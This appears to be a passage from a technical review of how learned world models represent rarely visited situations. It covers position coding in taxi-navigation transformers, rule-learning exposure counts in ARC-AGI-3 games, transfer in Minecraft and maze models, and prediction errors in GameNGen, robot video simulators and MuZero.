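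The model keeps a running record of its position. On rides of about 30 moves, erasing the positions encoded at earlier moves cut the reader's accuracy from 99.8% to 14.8%. Accuracy was 91.7% when the researchers kept the last six positions.

Another part of the network's activity encodes the compass bearing of the destination. Removing it left more than 99% of moves legal but cut the share of long trips that reached the destination from 94% to 23%. A model can therefore fail to reach its destination even if its map is intact.

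### Many intersections in few dimensions

Each layer's activity is a list of 1,600 numbers, so the model can't give each of its 4,516 intersection directions a separate dimension. Just 244 dimensions account for 90% of the variation among these directions. Networks can store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap, which researchers call superposition.

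*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) illustrates this with a small network that has only two dimensions to represent five features. If the features are usually present, the network stores only the two most important ones, at right angles. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, the network stores all five, spaced like the corners of a pentagon.

Overlap causes interference, because an active feature also produces a weaker signal for every feature whose direction partly matches its own. This does little harm when features are rarely active together, as with intersections, since a taxi is only ever at one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains that frequent or important features tend to get cleaner directions, while rare ones can be packed together with less harm. Superposition could therefore be another reason why a model represents rarely visited places less precisely. In the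 taxi model, the position signal was weaker at intersections whose directions overlapped with many others.

To see how interference can cause a mistake, let w be the strength of the signal for the taxi's true intersection. For another intersection whose direction is at an angle θ to the true one,

signal = w · cos θ + noise.

A wrong intersection outscores the right one if the noise exceeds w(1 − cos θ), where w is the strength and θ is the angle between the two intersections. The angle between an intersection and its nearest neighbour in this space averages 48.1°, which makes the margin about a third of w. The margin is 169 at a healthy strength of 509, but only 81 at a strength of 244. Noise is typically around 50, so a wrong intersection becomes much more likely to score highest as w falls.

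When the model mistakes one intersection for another, the two often have the same legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues sorted the intersections into 104 groups by which moves were legal. For 91% of them, the direction was closer to the average for its own group than to the average for any other. If the model confuses two intersections where a taxi can go only north or east, its next move will still be legal, and it can use its record of recent positions to correct the error.

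*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025) had already reported that sequence models tend to treat states alike if they have the same legal next moves. It presents this as a limitation, because such a model may recover only enough of the state to predict the next move. This description fits an early stage of training. Beckmann and colleagues trained a smaller random-walk model, which after 3,000 steps encoded the exact set of legal moves for 98.0% of intersections. At that stage, their reader identified position with 90% accuracy at only 21.8% of intersections, but after 300,000 steps it did so at 99.6%. The model still grouped intersections by their legal moves, but it had also learned to distinguish those within each group.

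### Losing the position late in a ride

Vafa and colleagues drew their maps using rides that were harder than the training rides. Beckmann and colleagues call these harder rides the stress test. The origin and goal were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in ordinary random-walk rides. The model still reached the goal on 81% of the stress rides, and the researchers could read its position with 99% accuracy, but 8.5% of the rides included an illegal move.

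Most of the model's illegal moves in the stress test occurred in states late in a ride and far from the goal, which Beckmann and colleagues define as at least 60 moves after the start with at least 20 still to go. These states make up 0.1% of ordinary rides. In the stress test, they make up 5.4% of states but account for 57.4% of illegal moves, so an illegal move is about 24 times as likely there as in other states.

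The model had little practice being far from its destination late in a ride because of how the researchers generated the random walks. A walk lasts at most 100 moves, and its destination is wherever it stops. After 60 moves, at most 40 remain, and a taxi that turns at random seldom gets 20 moves away in that time. In the stress test, the taxi's route wanders much as it did in training, but the destination is distant, so the taxi is more often still far from it late in the ride.

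In these states, the position signal is much weaker than usual. The noise also grows as a ride gets longer. The distance to the goal seems to have its own effect. When the researchers changed only the destination, from a near one to a distant one, the signal weakened in 87% of cases. They could not explain what purpose this serves.

They sorted the illegal moves by what was happening in the position signal just before each one. They also removed the noise while keeping the true position signal and measured how much this reduced the probability of an illegal move.

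| What happened | Share of illegal moves | Reduction after removing noise |
|---|---|---|
| A wrong intersection took over whose direction overlapped with the true one | 25% | 80% |
| A wrong intersection took over that had almost no overlap with the true one | 29% | 63% |
| The true intersection still had the strongest signal, but wrong ones affected the move | 24% | 90% |
| A separate signal for giving up was also active | 16% | 74% |

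Most of the rest occurred by chance. The researchers sampled each move according to the model's probabilities, so they occasionally drew one with an extremely low probability.

They also strengthened the signal for the correct intersection after every move. The share of stress rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%, eliminating about two thirds of the failures. In their runs of the detour test, successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, and the compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. The edit does not make the model a better navigator, because it supplies information the model should have maintained itself. But it probably would not have prevented so many illegal moves if the model had stored the wrong streets for those intersections. The smaller effect on detours means a weak position signal explains only some of the detour failures.

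### What the comparison says about coverage

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same measurements to models trained on the other rides. The table's third column gives the share of intersections at which their simple reader was at least 90% accurate. The last row describes a smaller random-walk model from a later study. A token is one item in a ride, such as a move, and the token counts include repeated passes through the data.

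| Training rides | Model size and training | Intersections read reliably | Street connections read correctly | Stress rides without illegal moves | Successful detour rides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 89 million parameters, total tokens not reported | 12.7% | 23.5% | 71.7% | 0.0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.5 billion parameters, 8.4 billion tokens | 17.1% | 12.2% | 74.7% | 0.2% |
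| Random walks | 1.5 billion parameters, 4.7 billion tokens | 99.6% | 89.2% | 91.5% | 63.1% |
| Random walks, smaller model | 88 million parameters, 28.4 billion tokens | 99.7% | 81.9% | 96.7% | 77.5% |

The shortest-path model differs from the large random-walk model in size, amount of data and type of ride. The noisy model is a fairer comparison because it has the same size and design as the large random-walk model and processed more tokens in total. Its reliable share was 17.1%, compared with 99.6% for the large random-walk model. But the noisy model made five passes through 31 million rides, while the large random-walk model made one pass through 91 million, so the number of different rides could also matter. The smaller random-walk model shows that a good map does not require 1.5 billion parameters, although it had four times as many layers as the shortest-path model and probably trained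 for much longer.

The low figures for the first two models also depend on which reader is used. In a separate experiment on the shortest-path model, a trained probe identified the position 92.3% of the time, compared with 53.9% for the simple reader. Vafa and colleagues' original probes had scored 91% for the shortest-path model and 92% for the noisy one. Both models therefore encode far more about position than the figures of 12.7% and 17.1% suggest.

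But the shortest-path and noisy models seem to use this information less than the random-walk models do. Editing the shortest-path model's representation of position along the probe's directions produced the intended move in only 20.5% of trials. Using the simple reader's directions raised this to 35.5%, still much lower than in the random-walk model. Position was also harder to read at intersections left out of a probe's training, where accuracy was 50.3% for the shortest-path model and 33.2% for the noisy one, compared with over 99% for the random-walk models.

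The difference is plausibly due to the range of situations the training data cover. Random walks include every legal move and reach each intersection by many routes. Shortest-path data contain almost no examples of a taxi that has left an efficient route, which would explain why one detour could make a model trained on them fail.

But changing the rides also changes the prediction task. On a random walk, almost any legal move may come next, so the model lowers its loss by learning exactly which moves are legal. On a shortest route, usually only one move is correct, and the model can learn to predict it without learning which other streets leave the intersection.

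Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, found a difference between two models that a lack of visits to some locations can't explain. They trained models of the same size and design on a million grids of 16 squares, with new names for the squares in each. One model predicted the steps of random walks. The other received a walk that visited every square exactly once, then had to produce the shortest path between two squares. Both therefore had information about the whole grid.

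The random-walk model developed a map-like code for position. From layer 8 of 12 onwards, it could complete loops perfectly even after the researchers erased its record of past directions. The shortest-path model relied on that record in every layer. On larger grids of 25 squares, the random-walk model predicted steps with 98.3% accuracy, while the shortest-path model solved only 3.6% of trips from one edge to the opposite one. Further training with random walks as input helped the shortest-path model on larger grids, but it still relied on the record of directions.

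These results suggest that the task matters as well as coverage. They do not fully separate the two effects, because walks that visit every square exactly once are much less varied than random walks. A cleaner experiment would keep the random-walk task and remove some streets or routes from the training data.

Even the random walks hardly ever produced states late in a ride and far from the goal. Beckmann and colleagues suggest adding such states to the training data, which would be one way to deliberately vary the data collected.

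### Predicting the next internal state

A change in the training objective can also improve the map. A transformer can look back at every earlier move, so next-move prediction doesn't force it to keep a compact summary of the taxi's current situation. Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025), in *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, added an objective that encourages the model to keep such a summary.

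Let hₜ be the activity in the model's final layer after t items of the ride. A small extra network takes hₜ and the next item, and predicts hₜ₊₁. Training then minimises

error in the next item + error in the predicted hₜ₊₁,

with a weight on the second error. In practice, the researchers also included a term that compares the moves predicted from the real and the predicted activity. They discard the extra network after training, so the finished model works like an ordinary transformer.

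They proved that if both predictions are perfect, hₜ contains all the information from the past that is relevant to the rest of the ride. One can predict the next item from hₜ, then predict hₜ₊₁ from hₜ and that item, then use hₜ₊₁ to predict the item after it, and so on to the end of the ride. Ordinary next-move prediction guarantees only the first of these steps.

Teoh and colleagues compared this method with ordinary training on the random walks, using models with 88 million parameters and six passes through the data. With random detours at 75% of moves, the method raised the share of valid rides from 85% to 95%. It also raised the compression score from 0.65 to 0.71 and reduced the effective number of dimensions in the activity from 160 to 53. Training the model to predict several future moves at once also raised the share of valid rides under these detours to 95%, but the compression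 score was 0.64.

Training a model to predict several moves ahead can also teach it false connections. In *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on two routes, A→C→E and B→D→E. Because C and D both lead to E, learning to predict two steps ahead strengthened a connection from A to D that never occurred in the data. They propose reducing such false shortcuts by training the model's predicted internal states to match the ones that follow.

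Next-latent prediction helped less on the original taxi tests. Teoh and colleagues had used only trips whose shortest route was at most 50 moves, to avoid mistaking poor long-range planning for a poor map. When Beckmann and colleagues ran the harder original tests on the same models, next-latent prediction raised the share of successful detour rides only from 77.5% to 78.5%, and the share of stress rides without illegal moves from 96.7% to 97.3%.

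The internal differences were clearer. Accuracy on street connections rose from 81.9% to 94.8%, and the share of moves at which a wrong intersection had the strongest signal fell from 0.56% to 0.24%. That share was 1.52% in the large random-walk model, which made only one pass through the data. Teoh and colleagues found that performance generally had not levelled off by then, so some of that model's errors may be due to short training.

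### Which of the original claims survive?

Vafa and colleagues use a behavioural definition, under which a model has recovered the world model if the sequences it can generate are exactly the legal ones. None of the three taxi models meets this standard, whatever their internal activity contains. The warning that nearly perfect next-move predictions can hide serious errors also applies to all three. But the claim that the random-walk model's map is incoherent attributes the errors to the map itself, and the behavioural tests can't distinguish errors in encoding the map from errors in using it.

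The map drawings can show false streets even when the model's information about the intersections is correct. For example, the taxi may be at X while the model's strongest position signal is for Y, where a street leads north. If the model moves north and X has no such street, the algorithm draws a false one at X.

The control with random errors does not rule out that the model has a good map but loses track of its position. After a single altered move, the rest of the ride still follows the original route, so the algorithm can repair the ride with a short false street to the next intersection. A model that has lost its position may make several more moves that fit Y, and the algorithm may then need a false street to somewhere farther away. The resulting drawing could therefore be much stranger than one produced by the same number of random errors.

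The compression test has a similar problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that failed the test, and in every pair their reader found the correct shared intersection at the end of both routes. When they kept the routes fixed and changed only the goal, the score fell from 98% for goals up to 4 moves away to 17% for goals more than 60 moves away.

A pair passes only if every move in 30 sampled continuations is acceptable. With distant goals, each continuation is typically about 85 moves long, or roughly 2,500 moves per pair. The test therefore detects many errors that arise long after the two routes have met. A bad model can also score well if it makes the same mistakes after both routes. Early in its training, the smaller random-walk model scored 0.40, although only 1.8% of its stress rides stayed on real streets.

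The evidence suggests that the random-walk model has a good map but unreliable access to it. The map is not perfect, because tests of its street connections still found errors. The original conclusion, that the map is poor, is much stronger for the two models trained on shortest paths. They failed the detour test almost completely, and their street connections were hard to read. But part of their low street score may come from the difficulty of reading their current position rather than from poor maps.

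The random-walk model is still uneven in the broader sense of "place". It encodes intersections accurately almost everywhere in Manhattan, but its position signal becomes unreliable late in a ride when the goal is still far away, which can happen at many different intersections. An error map that averaged over ordinary rides at each intersection would not show this weakness, because only one in a thousand states in those rides is both late and far from the goal.

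## How much experience does each part of an environment need, and what carries over to others?

The random walks gave the taxi model very few examples of being late in a ride and far from the goal. Theory predicts that networks learn such sparse regions slowly, but not how many examples a particular rule needs. *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* (Onoda, Kawano and colleagues, 2026) measured this number in ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of games in which the player has to discover the rules. The player presses keys or clicks on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells.

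### Counting exposures to a rule

The researchers read the rules from the games' program code and logged each time a rule applied in recordings of human play. In one game, for example, a tile rotates any piece placed on it, and in many games a bar shrinks with every move. They tracked 69 rules in 20 games, using 279 recordings, each ending when the player first completes the second level.

Scoring whole screens would not have worked. Most cells stay the same from one step to the next, so a program that copies the last screen gets 98.8% of them right. An average over a whole game would also mostly reflect its most frequent rules. The researchers therefore scored each rule separately, and only on the cells it changed:

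accuracy = correctly predicted cells among those the rule changed / all cells the rule changed.

A rule's *exposure* at any step is the number of times the rule has already occurred in the recording, so the count is zero at its first occurrence. Averaging the model's accuracy at each count over the recordings gives a learning curve. The *exposures to criterion* are the lowest count from which this curve stays at or above 80% until the recordings end. If a rule's accuracy reaches 80% after 12 exposures, dips to 70% at 40 and stays above 80% from 41 onward, its exposures to criterion are 41.

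The main model in the study, WARC, has 35 million parameters and predicts the next screen from the last three screens and actions. Onoda and colleagues first trained it on recordings of 16 or 17 other games. In a new game, WARC predicts each step before it receives the outcome, then makes 20 small parameter updates using events from the same recording.

| Model | Accuracy on changed cells | Rules that reached the criterion |
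|---|---|---|
| WARC | 69.1% | 81% |
| WARC without updates in the new game | 18.4% | 14% |
| WARC without training on other games | 35.0% | 49% |
| Lookup of similar earlier events | 32.9% | 23% |
| DreamerV3, trained on other games and updated | 25.9% | 9% |

WARC reached the criterion on 56 of the 69 rules, half of them within about 80 exposures. Without updates, it reached the criterion on only 10.

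Many recordings end well before a rule has occurred 80 times, since a rule that occurs at all in a recording typically occurs about 30 times. But the criterion is strict, because a single late dip in accuracy can delay reaching it. Partial learning comes much sooner, with accuracy already averaging 41.9% over the first four exposures. Updating WARC only after every fifth step, with the same total amount of training, lowered that average by 10.5 percentage points.

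These results exclude seven rules, such as picking up a key, that occur fewer than three times in the median recording containing them. The researchers left them out because a change that happens only once or twice leaves no later occurrence to predict. The results therefore don't show how well a model learns a rule when it will only ever get one or two examples.

Better predictions also improved play. The researchers used WARC to guide a simple exploring program towards actions whose predicted outcomes were new. The benchmark's efficiency score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number a human needs, on a scale from 0 to 100. The program scored 0.15 without WARC, 0.18 with a version of WARC that did not update, and 0.46 with one that did. It scored 1.39 with perfect predictions, so most of the remaining gap to 100 came from how the program chose its actions.

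### Does other experience in the same game help?

Training on the rest of a game taught WARC almost nothing about the rules left out of its training. Onoda and colleagues tested whether WARC had improved through general familiarity with each game by withholding occurrences of 32 rules from its updates. WARC trained just as much on the rest of the game and still had to predict the withheld events. Its accuracy on them was 1.2 percentage points lower than without any updates, a difference within the margin of error, and 42.9 points lower than when it trained on those events too.

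Experience with other games helped mainly by making new rules faster to learn. In a separate experiment with a variant of WARC, the researchers compared two training sets of similar size. After the same practice in new games, a model trained on two recordings from each of 20 games predicted 34.0% of screens perfectly, compared with 29.2% for a model trained on many recordings from four games. Before that practice, no version predicted more than 3% perfectly.

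Without updates, WARC could partly predict the effects of key presses and the movement of counters, which are similar in many games, but not the effects of clicks. Its median accuracy on counters was 32% for the 12 that resembled a counter in a training game and 2% for the other nine. With updates, it learned some rules of every kind, and it learned the effects of key presses fastest. But most of the 13 rules that did not meet the criterion were effects of key presses or clicks, so rules of the same kind can differ greatly in difficulty.

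### New positions, directions and objects

A model can score well on a rule by memorising particular events, so Onoda and colleagues compared exact repeats with occurrences that were new in some way. The table gives WARC's accuracy after five to nineteen exposures.

| What was new | Moves made by key press | Clicks |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 91.7% | 72.6% |
| The position | 86.9% | 54.6% |
| The direction of the move, or the object clicked | 77.3% | 35.6% |

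What was learned about movement carried over almost completely to new positions, but knowing the effect of clicking one object was much less useful for predicting the effect of clicking another.

In another test, WARC learned from one recording and then predicted other recordings of the same game without further updates. After 10 to 19 exposures, it predicted first-level events that were not in the training recording with about 80% accuracy for key presses and 70% for clicks. On the second level, which it had not trained on, its accuracy for clicks was only about 40%.

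The researchers built in part of this transfer by adding rotated copies of each event during updates and relabelling the movement keys to match. This assumes that the keys work alike in all four directions. Without the copies, the gap between repeated moves and moves in a new direction grew from 14.5 to 28.0 points. The gap for new positions changed by less than three points, so transfer to new positions did not depend on the copies.

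Rules can also carry over to cases where they don't hold. Once WARC had learned how an object moves, it predicted the same movement the first time a wall or another object blocked it. It then correctly left only 58% of the cells unchanged, compared with 89% for the version without updates. WARC needed separate experience of blocked moves. When the object had been blocked before, this difference disappeared from about the fifth exposure on.

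### Sharing experience between equivalent locations

In the two-room grid, a step east has the same effect in both rooms, but a model may predict that effect differently in each. If the model's input is the agent's coordinates, those in room B hardly appear in the training data. If the input is instead the distance to the nearest wall in each direction, many squares in room B produce exactly the same input as squares in room A.

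Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested this difference with two kinds of world model in an environment of four rooms, where actions followed the same rules in every room. They trained each model in one room and tested its one-step predictions in the others without further training. Models that received coordinates made larger errors in the new rooms, especially when the coordinates were far outside the training range. Models that received distances to obstacles were much more stable. Adding coordinates to the distances made predictions in new rooms worse.

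The comparison favours distances, because they don't change when a room is moved. The rooms also had different layouts, and a model given only its coordinates has no information about where a new obstacle stands, so some of its errors were unavoidable. Mesbah and Wu also found that a linear probe trained on a model's activity in one room did not always work in another. The network did not always encode the situation the same way, even where the same rule applied.

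A designer can also make a model share what it learns. *Physical Experience Builds Continual Spatial World Models* (Sun, 2026) used a circular maze of rings with gates that could open or close between visits. The state of the gates at one ring matched that at the next ring inward with probability 1 − ε. Sun set ε to 0.1, so even the best possible predictor would be right only 90% of the time.

One memory kept separate counts of matches for each pair of rings, and another pooled them in a single estimator. If the shared estimator starts by treating every probability as equally likely, its estimate after m matches in n observations is

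(m + 1)/(n + 2).

If nine locations are equivalent and visited equally often, pooling their data gives the estimator nine times as much data as it would have from one location alone. The standard error is therefore about a third as large.

After 64 training episodes, the shared estimator predicted with 89.8% accuracy, almost at the limit. The separate counts improved more slowly. Sun then removed one pair of rings from training. The shared estimator was still 89.8% accurate on that pair, while the methods that stored separate locations or whole past episodes stayed at about 56.6%. When ε was 0.5, so that one ring gave no information about the next, the estimator's accuracy stayed near 50% regardless of the number of training episodes.

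Sun specified in advance which locations were equivalent, but most agents would have to discover this. Sharing data between locations is harmful if they aren't equivalent. Suppose the states match 90% of the time at nine pairs of rings but only 10% of the time at a tenth. The pooled estimate is 82%, so the model predicts a match everywhere and is wrong 90% of the time at the tenth pair. More data of the same kind won't correct this. Keeping a separate count for that pair would eventually make the model right 90% of the time there.

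Training can also leave out combinations of familiar things. *World Models Favor Learned Priors over Visual Evidence* (2026) describes tests in which every rule and every starting state appeared in training, but not in the pairings tested. If a model fails on one of these pairings, the reason can't be that the rule or the starting state was missing from its training.

### How a place looks and what actions do there

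A world model may learn what a place looks like without learning what the agent's actions do there, or the other way round. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) separates the two in Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and build with blocks. The paper's agent, Dreamer 4, has a world model that predicts video from earlier frames and the player's keyboard and mouse actions. When a video has no recorded actions, the model receives a placeholder in place of them.

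The researchers compared the predicted frames with real ones using two measures. Peak signal-to-noise ratio, or PSNR, is

PSNR = 10 · log₁₀(M²/E) decibels,

where M is the highest possible pixel value and E is the average squared error per pixel. Halving the squared error raises PSNR by about 3 decibels. The structural similarity index, or SSIM, compares patterns of brightness and contrast in small patches of the two images, and identical images score 1.

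Both scores depend heavily on how predictable the video is, so Hafner and colleagues rescaled them:

relative score = (score − score without actions)/(score with all actions − score without actions).

A relative score of 0% means a model did no better than one trained without any actions, and 100% means it matched one trained with all of them. If those two models scored 15 and 20 decibels, for example, a relative score of 76% would correspond to 18.8 decibels, not to 76% of the predictions being right.

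In the first experiment, the model trained on all 2,541 hours of video but received the actions for only some of them. With 10 hours of actions, it reached 53% on PSNR and 75% on SSIM. With 100 hours, it reached 85% and 100%. The model could therefore learn most of what it needed from the video alone.

For the second experiment, the researchers divided the recordings by region. Most of Minecraft takes place in the Overworld, which has forests, deserts and oceans. The Nether is an underworld of lava and red blocks, and the End has yellow blocks and black towers. The model trained on video from all three regions but received actions only for the Overworld. When tested in the Nether and the End, it reached 76% on PSNR and 80% on SSIM. In an earlier experiment, a model trained without Nether video had generated Nether scenes poorly. The model thus needed video to learn what the Nether looks like,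 but could apply much of what it had learned about actions in the Overworld there.

Walking and turning the camera work much the same way in all three regions, and they probably account for much of the change between frames. The averages can't show whether the model also learned rules specific to one region. In the Nether, for example, water evaporates when a player pours it from a bucket. A model that carried over the Overworld's rule would make the same type of mistake as WARC made with blocked moves, but the mistake would hardly affect the average. Each test also began with 320 frames of real video, so the model had already received images of the immediate surroundings.

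When no recorded actions are available, some methods infer them from changes in the video. *Olaf-World* (2026) reports that these inferred actions often fail to transfer because they are mixed up with details of the scene. A step forward can then have unrelated codes in a forest and in a cave. *Olaf-World* instead ties each code to the change it produces in the features of a separate, fixed video network. The model could then adapt to a new set of controls using about one minute of labelled video.

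*ShadowDancer* (2026) gives examples of transfer between maps for actions absent from training. The researchers modified a game to add a new character and a two-handed sword, recorded the character walking, turning and attacking on one map, and used the recordings to control generated video on other maps. The character's gait and the swing of the sword carried over. These examples were selected, so they show that such transfer is possible but not how often it works.

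If an action is rare in every location, visiting more places will not necessarily help a model learn its effects. In *OnlineWM* (2026), a video model had particular trouble following the command to look up, which was relatively uncommon in its training data. A model trained by interacting with Minecraft followed the commands more accurately, even when it started from images that looked nothing like the game.

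### Recognising a known environment or learning a new one

Some world models adapt without changing their parameters, by using a long record of earlier observations and actions as context. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Context and Diversity Matter*, distinguish two ways in which this can happen. In *environment recognition*, the model has stored how each training environment works and uses the context only to determine which one it is in:

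P(next observation) = Σ P(e | context) · Pₑ(next observation | recent observations and actions), summed over the training environments e.

In *environment learning*, the model works out the transitions from the context itself. Suppose a delivery robot has trained in four buildings and enters a fifth. If it relied on recognition, it would treat the new building as a mixture of the old ones, and its predictions could stay wrong however long it explored. If it used learning instead, it would know little about the building at first, but its predictions would improve as it moved around.

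Wang and colleagues derived an error limit for each method. For recognition in a new environment, the limit includes the mismatch between that environment and the most similar one from training, and a longer context can't remove this term. For learning, the limit is

√(2 · O · S · A · ln(4O/δ))/√T.

O, S and A are the numbers of possible observations, states and actions, T is the length of the context in steps, and δ is the allowed probability that the limit does not hold. The error can fall towards zero, but a more complex environment requires a longer context. These formulas are useful for comparing the two methods but not for predicting how many steps a real model needs. On the 100-square floor, with four actions and δ = 0.05, the theorem for learning applies only after about 6.6 million steps.

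To test the theory, the researchers trained one model on 128 mazes and another on 32,000. Both received 320 million frames, from recordings of 10,000 steps each. The table shows the PSNR of their next-frame predictions, in decibels.

| Training mazes | Familiar mazes, after 10,000 steps | New mazes, after 1 step | New mazes, after 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 26.00 | 17.54 | 21.52 |
| 32,000 | 25.05 | 16.37 | 24.65 |

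The model with fewer training mazes was slightly better in familiar mazes. It was also better in new mazes at first, but the model with more training mazes overtook it and finished 3.1 decibels ahead, which corresponds to about half the squared error. A model trained on 32,000 mazes in recordings of only 100 steps reached just 20.31 decibels in new mazes, which suggests that a model needs practice using a long context as well as variety.

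Wang and colleagues then shuffled some of the observations in the context. This harmed the model trained on 32,000 mazes more than the other model, as one would expect if it was learning the maze from the context and the other relied more on stored knowledge. In a second environment, where a cart balances a pole, they varied gravity and the size and weight of the parts. A model trained on only four versions predicted those well and new ones badly. A copy saved earlier in its training was worse on the familiar versions but better on the new ones. Longer training can therefore widen the gap between familiar and unfamiliar environments.

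The number of training environments may also explain one of Onoda and colleagues' results. They built a version of WARC that kept a memory of the whole recording instead of updating its parameters, and it met the criterion for only 16% of the rules. It had trained on 16 or 17 games, which may be too few to learn how to use such a memory in a new game. When it could also update its parameters, it matched the original WARC.

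## What goes wrong in rarely visited places, and how does it affect planning?

When a world model has few examples of a situation, it often predicts what usually happens in similar ones. WARC, for example, predicted that objects would move even when a wall was blocking them. Such errors are easy to see in models that generate whole scenes. They do the most harm when an agent plans with the model, because planning steers the agent towards some errors more than others.

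### Generated games

*Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines* (Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues, 2024) introduced GameNGen, an early example of a neural network that generates a playable game. The researchers trained an agent to play the shooting game *Doom* and recorded it throughout training, from random button presses to skilled play. They then trained an image generator to produce each new frame from the previous 64 frames and actions. When people compared generated clips of up to about three seconds with clips of the real game, they picked out the real one only 58% to 60% of the time.

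Even at the end of its training, the agent had not explored all of the game's locations and interactions. GameNGen made mistakes when human players tried the ones the agent had missed.

To see how much the recorded play mattered, Valevski and colleagues trained a second model on play by a program that pressed buttons at random. They tested both models on recordings of people playing and grouped the test scenes by distance from the starting point. The table gives image accuracy after three seconds of generated play, measured as PSNR in decibels.

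| Distance from the start | Model trained on the agent's play | Model trained on random play |
|---|---|---|
| Near | 20.9 | 20.2 |
| Medium | 20.2 | 16.5 |
| Far | 17.5 | 15.4 |

Near the start, where both players had presumably spent a lot of time, the models were almost equally accurate. At medium distances, the second model's squared error was more than twice the first model's, a gap of 3.7 decibels. Far from the start, both models did worse. The researchers sorted the scenes by hand after playing in both models and noticing where each did well, so the comparison is better as an illustration than as a test.

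GameNGen could also create an enemy when a player kept shooting. Valevski and colleagues explain that the training agent usually shot when enemies were present, so a shot in its recordings was good evidence of an enemy. Suppose that enemies are present 20% of the time, and that the agent shoots in 90% of those moments and in 5% of the others. Enemies are then present in 0.18/(0.18 + 0.04), or about 82%, of the moments when it shoots. If the recent frames don't otherwise show whether an enemy is present, predicting one is the best guess for the agent's own play, but a bad guess when a person fires down an empty corridor. The agent may have crossed that corridor thousands of times, but it hardly ever fired there without a target.

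A similar error appeared in Oasis, a model that generates Minecraft. Hafner and colleagues asked a person to attempt 16 tasks in several generated versions of the game. The player completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4's world model, five in the large version of Oasis, and none in the small version or in another model, Lucid-v1. In the large Oasis, the player could place torches, open a door and fill a window with glass. But when the player tried to build something, Oasis added large structures after only a few blocks. People who place a few blocks in a row are often starting a wall or a house, which may be why the model filled in the rest.

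Dreamer 4's developers ran this test themselves. The models differed in design, size and length of memory, so the test doesn't show which difference prevented the errors. Even with Dreamer 4, items in the player's inventory were sometimes unclear or changed over time.

To teach their agent its tasks, Hafner and colleagues filled half of the training data with recordings in which a player completed a task. They left these recordings out when they trained the world model to predict what happens next, to avoid over-optimistic predictions. A model that learns about fights mainly from players who won, for example, will predict too many victories.

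### Missed grasps

Robot simulators have the same problem when most of their training examples are successes. In *WorldOracle*, Duan, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested seven video models that predict the results of a robot's or a person's movements. They recorded real attempts to pick up fruit, hang towels, pour water and open or close drawers. They then gave each model the first camera image and the recorded movements, and compared its video with what had happened. In one example, the real gripper missed a piece of fruit, but the generated video showed a successful grasp.

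For one of the robots, the AgiBot G2, about 20% of the attempts in the training recordings failed or went poorly. The researchers included these attempts so the models could learn the consequences of mistakes. In the test recordings, about 40% of attempts failed. A model that showed every attempt succeeding would therefore be right about 80% of the time in training but only about 60% in the test.

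The table gives scores out of 100 for two of the models on this robot. The alignment scores measure how closely the arm and the objects followed their real paths during the first 30 seconds. The overall score also covers appearance and whether each attempt ended with the objects in the right state.

| Model | Arm alignment | Object alignment | Overall, first 30 seconds | Overall, full two minutes |
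|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 | 89.4 | 45.4 | 54.0 | 26.6 |
| IRASim | 78.8 | 29.1 | 49.2 | 35.0 |

All seven models predicted the arm or hand more accurately than the object. This isn't very surprising, since the recorded movements almost determine where the arm goes, while the model has to infer what the arm does to the fruit. In one drawer task, a model followed the real motion closely but showed the drawer open after the robot had closed it. The best model overall, GE-Sim 2.0, also followed the arm better than it predicted the state of the objects, though its score fell only from 73.9 to 63.3 over the full recordings.

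These scores combine successful and failed attempts, so they don't show how often a model turned a miss into a grasp.

### Errors that rarity doesn't explain

In all these cases the model predicted the usual outcome instead of the actual one, but the situation was not always rare. Whether a grasp succeeds may depend on a few millimetres that are hard to see in a camera image. If a model can't tell a good grasp from a near miss, it will tend to predict the more common result, and more examples of both won't help much. Duan and colleagues found that picking fruit was the hardest task for GE-Sim 2.0 and several other models, and they suggest that small objects and precise contact are difficult in themselves. They present their explanations as hypotheses, because the models differed in too many ways to isolate a cause.

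Short memory causes other errors, even in places the training agent visited often. GameNGen's memory of 64 frames covers a little over three seconds. If a player clears a room, leaves, and comes back ten seconds later, the model has no record of the fight and can only predict the room's state from clues on the screen, such as the player's remaining ammunition. A somewhat longer memory might not fix this. When Valevski and colleagues increased the number of frames from 4 to 64, average PSNR rose only from 22.26 to 22.36, and they think the design or training method would have to change. But the average may understate the benefit of memory if few frames depend on events from several seconds earlier.

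WARC's mistake with blocked objects, in contrast, disappeared after a few examples, so rarity is a good explanation for that one.

A rollout can also create unfamiliar situations. A small error can produce an image unlike any in the training data, and the next prediction starts from that image. Without a countermeasure, GameNGen's pictures deteriorated after 10 to 20 frames. Valevski and colleagues largely prevented this by adding noise to the earlier frames during training, so the network learned to correct flawed input.

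Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019), in *Model Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, trained agents inside a learned model of Atari games, where errors built up over each rollout. To limit this, they usually restarted from a real recorded state every 50 steps. The agent then couldn't learn directly about consequences more than 50 steps away, so they added an estimate of later reward at the end of each rollout.

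### MuZero's predictions for actions it seldom takes

MuZero learns its model from its own play, with a loss based on reward, value and policy. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues tested whether the model could also evaluate behaviour that MuZero seldom tries. They trained 30 agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft and 20 to play the Atari game *Breakout*. They used versions of these environments without randomness, so the same actions from the same state always earned the same reward.

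In states that an agent reached in its own play, the researchers examined every possible sequence of eight actions in the pole task and four in the other two. The pole task has two actions, which makes 256 sequences per state. For each sequence they calculated

error = |real discounted reward − predicted discounted reward|.

In all three environments, the error was larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. The pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because the agents had settled on fewer actions and so had less recent data about the others.

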